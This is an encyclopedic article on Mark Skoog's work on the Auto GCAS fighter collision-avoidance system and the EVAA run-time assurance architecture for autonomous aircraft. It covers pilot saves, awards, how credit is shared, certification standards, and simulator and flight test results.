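The aircraft recovered about 3,000 feet above the ground, which is high for Auto GCAS. The software had calculated the recovery as if the afterburner would stay on and the pilot would stay unconscious, so it allowed more room. O'Sullivan did not know at first whether the student or the computer had flown the recovery. They worked it out afterward from the head-up display recording.

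The two pilots later visited NASA Armstrong and met Skoog and other engineers.

### Confirmed saves

The published count has grown steadily:

- By early 2015, Burns counted two pilots.
- In May 2016, the Arizona rescue was the fourth, according to Airman Magazine.
- In June 2019, the total was seven aircraft and eight pilots, as Dyer, in *Auto GCAS team presented with Collier Trophy*, reported.
- In August 2020, it was nine aircraft and ten pilots, according to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s Seven Years Ahead* (2020), a sponsored article.
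- Two undated AFRL pages give later totals. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* has ten aircraft and 11 pilots, and the laboratory's page on Auto GCAS has 11 and 12.
- Lockheed Martin's undated page has the highest total, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

Neither the Air Force nor the company appears to have published a dated total for 2025 or 2026, but the system has already exceeded one official forecast. Airman Magazine reported that the Air Force expected it to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life.

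Some of these pilots might have survived anyway. The first was conscious and pulled 7 g himself, more than the system's automatic 5 g. The Arizona case is more convincing because the student was unconscious. The totals leave out any crashes of aircraft that had the system, so they are not enough to calculate a success rate. LaCourse and Dubois died before the retrofit could help them, so their deaths are evidence of the harm caused by delay, not of a failed fly-up.

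### The F-35 and other aircraft

The F-35 was originally due to get Auto GCAS in about 2026, according to Mönch. Flight tests finished in 2018, and AFRL says the system moved to the F-35 in 2019. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) wrote that it would "eventually" protect more than 3,200 F-35s. These sources don't give the number now equipped, and the 12 aircraft that Lockheed Martin lists as saved by the system are all F-16s. The F-22 has a simpler version that uses the automatic recovery with a preset altitude instead of a terrain scan.

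The US Navy was slower to adopt Auto GCAS. Its F/A-18 Super Hornets had a terrain warning system that relied on the pilot to respond. On October 15, 2024, two crew members died when an EA-18G Growler, a closely related aircraft, hit terrain near Mount Rainier. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 automatic ground collision avoidance makes strides* quotes budget documents in which the Navy acknowledged that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades. By September 2026, the Navy was preparing to install the system on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. On December 2, 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's Defense Ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to install Auto GCAS on Israeli F-16s.

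### Honors

Skoog has one major award to himself. He shared two with one other person each, and most of the rest went to teams.

| Year | Honor | Awarding body | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | Tony LeVier Flight Test Safety Award | Flight Test Safety Committee | AFTI/F-16 ground collision avoidance |
| 2003 | Tony LeVier Flight Test Safety Award | Flight Test Safety Committee | Team for the midair collision system |
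| 2010 | European flight test safety award | Flight Test Safety Committee | Billie Flynn and Skoog |
| 2011 | Laureate Award, IT/Electronics | Aviation Week | Auto GCAS team |
| 2017 | Service to America Medals | Partnership for Public Service | Skoog, finalist only |
| 2017 | Tony LeVier Flight Test Safety Award | Flight Test Safety Committee | Skoog alone |
| 2018 | Robert J. Collier Trophy | National Aeronautic Association | Auto GCAS team |
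| 2020 | Achievement Award, Government | USGIF | Skoog and Loyd Hook |

Swihart and Griffin accepted the 2011 Laureate Award for the team, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *Wright-Patterson R&D programs honored with Laureate Awards* (2011). AFRL and Lockheed Martin also list Laureate Awards in 2016 and 2019, but Lockheed Martin attributes those to the midair and combined collision avoidance systems.

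FedSmith's *2017 Sammies finalists announced* (2017) lists Skoog as one of four finalists for the Service to America Medal in national security and international affairs. The medals' site calls him an honoree, which can give the impression that he won. TIME's *Federal Workers Who Made a Difference* lists another of the four, Alex Mahoney, among the winners. Mahoney's team delivered aid in Syria and Iraq.

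The LeVier award, named for a Lockheed test pilot, is better evidence of what Skoog did himself. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Mark Skoog Award Citation* credits him with improving how the system handles terrain data, shortening software verification, leading two flight test programs, and developing techniques for hazardous testing that remained the standard. The European award is harder to interpret because the committee gave it either for an act that helped avoid a test accident or for the best safety presentation at a workshop, and its list of winners does not show which.

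The Collier Trophy, presented on June 13, 2019, recognized the rapid work on the F-35 as well as wider use on F-16s and in civil aviation.

### How much of the credit is Skoog's?

David McBride, director of NASA Armstrong, called Skoog "the key person to make it happen," but he was praising a member of his own staff for an awards program. Payton's praise is stronger evidence because she came from the Air Force side. She credited Skoog's persistence with getting the technology into operation and said he understood how to change a culture.

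Others came up with the idea. The same profile credits Lockheed Martin, while Airman Magazine credits five unnamed AFRL scientists. Engineers from the Air Force and from Lockheed's predecessor, General Dynamics, shared the 1986 work, so each organization has a fair claim. USGIF mentions neither organization when it describes Skoog and Hook as leading the development of "NASA's" system.

Like Skoog, Barfield stayed with the project, and Griffin worked on it from at least 1998 to 2020. Mapes and the oversight council also played a large part in the funding decision.

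McBride's phrase is fair if it refers to testing the system, improving its use of terrain data and keeping the program going when support failed. It would be wrong as a claim that Skoog invented Auto GCAS or built most of it. In NASA's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Team Wins the 2018 Collier Trophy*, Skoog said he was honored to be part of the team. AviationPros' *NAA Awards the 2018 Collier Trophy to the Auto GCAS Team* lists eight organizations as winners and no individuals.

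## From collision avoidance to autonomous aircraft

After the fighter tests, Skoog's group at NASA began adapting Auto GCAS to aircraft that can't pull 5 g. Between 2012 and 2017, the group restructured the software to suit any type of vehicle and began working with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on versions for small drones and light aircraft. This chronology comes from Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. Loyd Hook, Skoog's main collaborator in this period, teaches computer engineering at the University of Tulsa. He also owns an aviation autonomy software company, according to *Loyd Hook*, a profile from the aerospace engineering society AIAA.

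A fighter can usually avoid terrain by climbing, but a light aircraft often climbs too slowly to do so. At 90 knots, climbing at 500 feet a minute, it gains about 55 feet for every 1,000 feet it travels, so it will hit any long slope steeper than that if it keeps going straight. The version for these aircraft therefore predicts several escape paths, including climbing turns to either side, and acts only when the last one that clears the terrain is about to become unusable. The team also kept everything specific to one aircraft out of the main program. A separate piece of code, the coupler, turns a requested maneuver into commands for that aircraft's autopilot.

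Skoog (2016) explained in *Traveler Trustworthy Autonomy* that by January 2016 three years of NASA seed funding had moved this work toward software for autonomous flight. His slides for the project that followed, Traveler, describe a drone that would take medical supplies to an injured person in the wilderness after a 911 call, planning its own route and arranging its own refueling. Traveler's successor, Resilient Autonomy, was a joint project of NASA, the FAA and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, meant to produce both the software for such aircraft and a way to certify it.

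### How run-time assurance works

Aviation authorities normally approve software on evidence, gathered before it flies, that every part works as intended. For a program that learns, or a cheap autopilot whose maker kept no certification records, nobody may be able to produce that evidence. Run-time assurance (RTA) allows such a program to fly under supervision:

1. An untrusted controller flies the mission. It can be a machine-learning program, an uncertified autopilot or, as in Auto GCAS, a human pilot.
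2. A trusted monitor repeatedly compares the aircraft's situation with a safety boundary, which designers must set early enough for a recovery to work.
3. When the aircraft reaches the boundary, a switch disconnects the untrusted controller and connects a trusted recovery controller.
4. The recovery controller flies a simple, well-tested maneuver away from the danger.
5. Once the aircraft is safe, the switch can return control to the untrusted controller.

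Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues set out the requirements for this protection in *ASTM F3269*. Every condition in which the untrusted controller may fly needs a monitor that can detect trouble and a recovery that can get the aircraft out of it. If either is missing, designers must build it or forbid flying in that condition. The trusted parts must meet the standard of proof that the untrusted controller would otherwise have had to meet. This is easier because they are simpler, and they can stay the same when somebody updates the untrusted controller.

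Skoog co-wrote *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016), which applied the method to autopilots for light aircraft.

### What EVAA adds

An aircraft without a pilot has to avoid other hazards besides the ground. Skoog argued on an Aviation Week podcast in May 2021 that a single monitor covering every hazard would become as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it oversees. He and Hook rejected this design, which they called the "mother of all" monitor.

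Their alternative was the Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which has a separate, simple monitor for each hazard. Skoog compared it to the way pilots scan, checking the terrain and then the traffic. Several monitors may request control of the aircraft at once, so each calculates how bad the outcome would be if it did not get control, using a replaceable table of weights called the rules of behavior. A component called the Moral Compass, which does no moral reasoning despite its name, gives control to the monitor with the highest figure.

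EVAA also checks its own health and the consistency of its data. A second switch determines what happens when the data becomes unreliable, so that the safety monitors can keep working in an emergency.

### When the monitors disagree

Suppose a small drone is flying up a valley toward a ridge. A light aircraft is approaching, and the drone is drifting toward closed airspace on its right. The numbers below are invented, as is the formula, which multiplies the chance of each bad outcome by its weight. The top two weights follow the order in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, where Skoog associated a drone hitting another aircraft with loss of life and a drone hitting the ground with loss of property.

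| Monitor | Outcome if ignored | Chance | Weight | Consequence | Requested maneuver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Collision kills someone in the other aircraft | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | Dive to the right |
| Ground | Drone hits the ridge | 0.9 | 20 | 18 | Climb |
| Airspace | Drone enters the closed area | 1.0 | 5 | 5 | Turn left |

The Moral Compass gives control to the traffic monitor, and the drone dives to the right. Even if the drone hits the hillside (20 points) inside the closed area (5 points), the total harm is 25 points. Following the ground monitor would have left the 60-point collision risk in place, so the rule led to the better choice.

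On the podcast, Skoog gave the example of a driver who must choose between running over a cat and going off a cliff. When exactly one of two things must happen, avoiding the worse one is the same as accepting the milder one. This stops being true if avoiding one danger makes another worse.

If there were a campsite on that hillside, the diving drone would have an 80 percent chance of killing someone. The dive would then score 80, more than the collision it avoids. The Moral Compass would still choose the traffic monitor, because the ground monitor calculated its score of 18 for the drone's present course, not the dive. Once the dive began, the ground monitor's score would rise to 80, and it would take over and pull the drone back up toward the other aircraft. Control could then pass back and forth between the monitors while both dangers got closer.

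One way to avoid this mistake is to add up, for each available maneuver $m$, the harm from every hazard that would follow it, and to choose the smallest total:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \sum_i p_i(m)\,w_i$$

Here $p_i(m)$ is the chance of outcome $i$ after maneuver $m$, and $w_i$ is its weight. But every monitor would then have to evaluate every other monitor's maneuvers, and the simple, separate programs would start to merge into the single complicated program that Skoog wanted to avoid.

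One aim of Traveler was to study how the monitors affect each other when nothing coordinates them, and its test flights included conflicts between monitors. A diagram of EVAA's second version includes the label "Non-Viable Maneuvers by Consequence," which may mean that the software could rule out a maneuver that would do more harm, but Skoog did not explain the label in the slides. Nagarajan and colleagues called for more research on how to settle conflicts between monitors.

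### Skoog's case for trusting it

Skoog told the podcast that people treat drones like toddlers near a street, with a remote pilot holding the child's hand through the radio link. In his analogy, the parents hand over the car keys years later because the child has learned what can hurt people and has shown that it follows the rules. EVAA would build that record in flight tests and simulations that put the aircraft through many hazardous situations. Skoog wanted enough data to trust it as much as a human, but gave no figure.

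The analogy is weakest for new hazards. A teenager who has learned to avoid cyclists will probably also slow down for a horse, but EVAA has only the monitors engineers have given it. Its good record with terrain and traffic is therefore poor evidence of how it would handle a danger that no monitor covers.

Skoog answered that new monitors are easy to add. By spring 2021 the same collision avoidance code handled terrain, aircraft, obstacles and airspace, and he thought the team could have weather avoidance running in a simulator within four weeks. Sharing code leaves less to certify, but one mistake could disable several monitors together, much as a programming error could have affected all three of the AFTI/F-16's flight computers.

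A regulator, or whoever has authority over the place where the aircraft flies, would set the weights. Skoog insisted that EVAA does not dictate them. Graham Warwick, one of the interviewers, gave the example of a drone that crosses open country in Oklahoma and switches to local rules on noise and privacy when it reaches Tulsa. Warwick also recalled that some people had worried that the test flights would disturb wild animals, and that Skoog wanted the rules to address this concern.

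A reader commented below the transcript that moral compasses are "geographically diverse," and asked about one defined by Nazis. Replaceable rules partly meet this objection, since two cities that disagree about noise can each have their own table. EVAA's basic order of priorities, with people first, then property, then the mission, is also fairly uncontroversial. But EVAA would apply any regulator's weights, even a bad one's. Changing the weights also undermines some of the test evidence and requires new tests, because a new table can put a different monitor in control in the same situation.

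### Where the industry standard came from

In September 2017, the standards organization ASTM International published F3269, a standard for run-time assurance on drones. In their joint slides, Hook and Skoog wrote that the FAA, on hearing about EVAA, declared that the team had found "the golden ring for certifying autonomy," and that ASTM set up a working group to capture the concept. Skoog gave a more modest account in his own slides, writing that the team's involvement grew out of its work with the FAA on Auto GCAS and that it vetted its findings through the ASTM group.

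Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the second edition, trace the basic design to a 1998 paper by Seto and others. They credit a 2015 study by Schierman and others as the first they knew of to discuss the technical challenges of using that design at several levels of a complex system. They write that EVAA prompted discussion of conflicts between monitors, and that papers by Hook, Skoog and colleagues influenced the second edition's requirements for designs with several monitors.

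Nagarajan and colleagues did not write the first edition, so they can't say for certain why ASTM formed the original group. Still, the history they give makes it hard to credit EVAA with the general idea. The AFTI/F-16's fly-up had followed much the same pattern in the 1980s. EVAA's clearest contribution is to the rules for multiple monitors, which ASTM added in the second edition. ASTM (2021) published that edition in November, with ground collision avoidance as its first worked example.

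### What flew and what stayed in the simulator

EVAA's flight tests on a small drone began in May 2017. In a test with a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone, control passed between a program that followed a planned route, a monitor for airspace limits and the ground collision monitor. Skoog had also planned an emergency mission for early 2018, in which the drone would fly part of the way without a radio link or a safety pilot. His later slides with Hook do not mention this mission.

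According to Norris and Warwick in *NASA Tests 'Moral Compass' For Autonomous Aircraft*, Resilient Autonomy was supposed to test the second version on two HQ-90 drones. The HQ-90 takes off vertically, has a wingspan of almost 15 feet and can fly for about 12 hours. A photograph in NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* shows staff fitting a wing to one in October 2020. By then the pandemic had disrupted the project. In *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity*, Williams (2021) described how the team switched from flight tests to simulators in different places because of lockdown.

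NASA confirmed in a later article that the team had not completed the flight tests. It is unclear from this wording whether either HQ-90 flew with EVAA. The project flew a different drone, the Alta 8, in March 2021, but NASA's *The Resilient Autonomy Project Flies the Alta 8* describes those flights as data collection for a navigation module.

NASA called the simulator results very promising. EVAA avoided midair collisions at a rate well above the standards then being considered for small drones. Its forced landing function, which guides an aircraft to a safe place to land, did at least as well as human pilots in rural and wilderness areas. The team checked many of the landing function's results in the field. The article gives no figures for either the collision avoidance or the landing claim.

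### Results for light aircraft

The FAA sponsored two more detailed evaluations of EVAA's ground collision function, and they disagree about nuisance activations.

Hook, Urban and colleagues, in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (dated 2025 on the cover and March 2024 on the documentation page), simulated a Cessna 172, a common training aircraft, in more than 60,000 random conditions over Southern California. EVAA acted in 49,804 of these cases and prevented a crash in 98.45 percent of them, leaving about 770 crashes. Many of these happened in steep mountains when the aircraft was near its minimum flying speed. Left-turning escapes worked 96.61 percent of the time, compared with 98.78 percent for right-turning ones, and the software also predicted the aircraft's path less accurately in left turns.

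The Tulsa team measured how often EVAA would act unnecessarily by running it on position data from more than 8,000 real Cessna flights around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles. None of the flights had ended in a collision, but EVAA would have activated at least once on 34.05 percent of them, mostly near airports. The software already ignored the ground in rectangles around runways. In the March 2021 data, which covered about 930 flight hours, ignoring those areas cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819, leaving about two an hour.

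Some of these may be errors in the method, because the team had to reconstruct each aircraft's bank angle from position reports about a second apart and left out the wind. But the simulations also suggest that EVAA acted too early, since most recoveries cleared the terrain with plenty of room. Hook had helped develop EVAA and Skoog advised on tuning it, so the evaluation was not independent, though the poor nuisance result makes it unlikely that they were hiding the software's faults.

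Blackbird Aerospace, a California company, flew EVAA on a research aircraft with a commercially available autopilot. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports low nuisance over 53 flights and 61.3 hours, including flight at 500 feet and around airports. The system also avoided the terrain when the crew recreated real accidents. However, the tests exposed "critical deficiencies" in the software, for which the roadmap refers readers to a separate technical report.

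The two teams labeled their software versions differently, and 61 hours of test flying is a small sample compared with thousands of hours of ordinary flights. Blackbird's proposed limit is one nuisance activation per ten hours for an aircraft flying continuously low over mountains. The Tulsa rate for March was about 20 times that limit. That flying should have been easier, though much of it was training with repeated landings.

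LeClair and colleagues were optimistic about certification for small single-engine aircraft. They proposed keeping the collision software separate from the autopilot, so that a false command could produce only the normal movements a certified autopilot allows. They also wanted the FAA to accept a small risk that the system would cause a crash, weighed against the crashes it would prevent, as the agency already does for systems that prevent midair collisions. Their proposal to the FAA did not amount to approval of EVAA.

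### After NASA

Skoog had left NASA by February 2022, when he became an adviser on autonomous systems to Jump Aero. The company plans to fly emergency responders to people in need, a mission similar to that of Traveler's medical drone. Skoog called the plan "an appealing early commercialization pathway" for his technologies. The announcement of his role does not commit the company to using EVAA.

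He continued to publish with Hook. The Tulsa report cites two conference papers from 2023 that Skoog co-authored. One evaluated how well EVAA's ground collision function predicts an aircraft's path. The other examined automatic safety systems for light aircraft, and the Tulsa team cites it for an estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent about 110 deaths a year in US general aviation.

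Resilient Autonomy has ended, according to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Ends, Autonomy Research Ongoing*. NASA named the Defense Department, the FAA and Alaska's bush pilots among those looking into the software. The best-documented uses of EVAA since then are the Tulsa and Blackbird evaluations, and accounts of them don't describe any aircraft that carries it in regular service.
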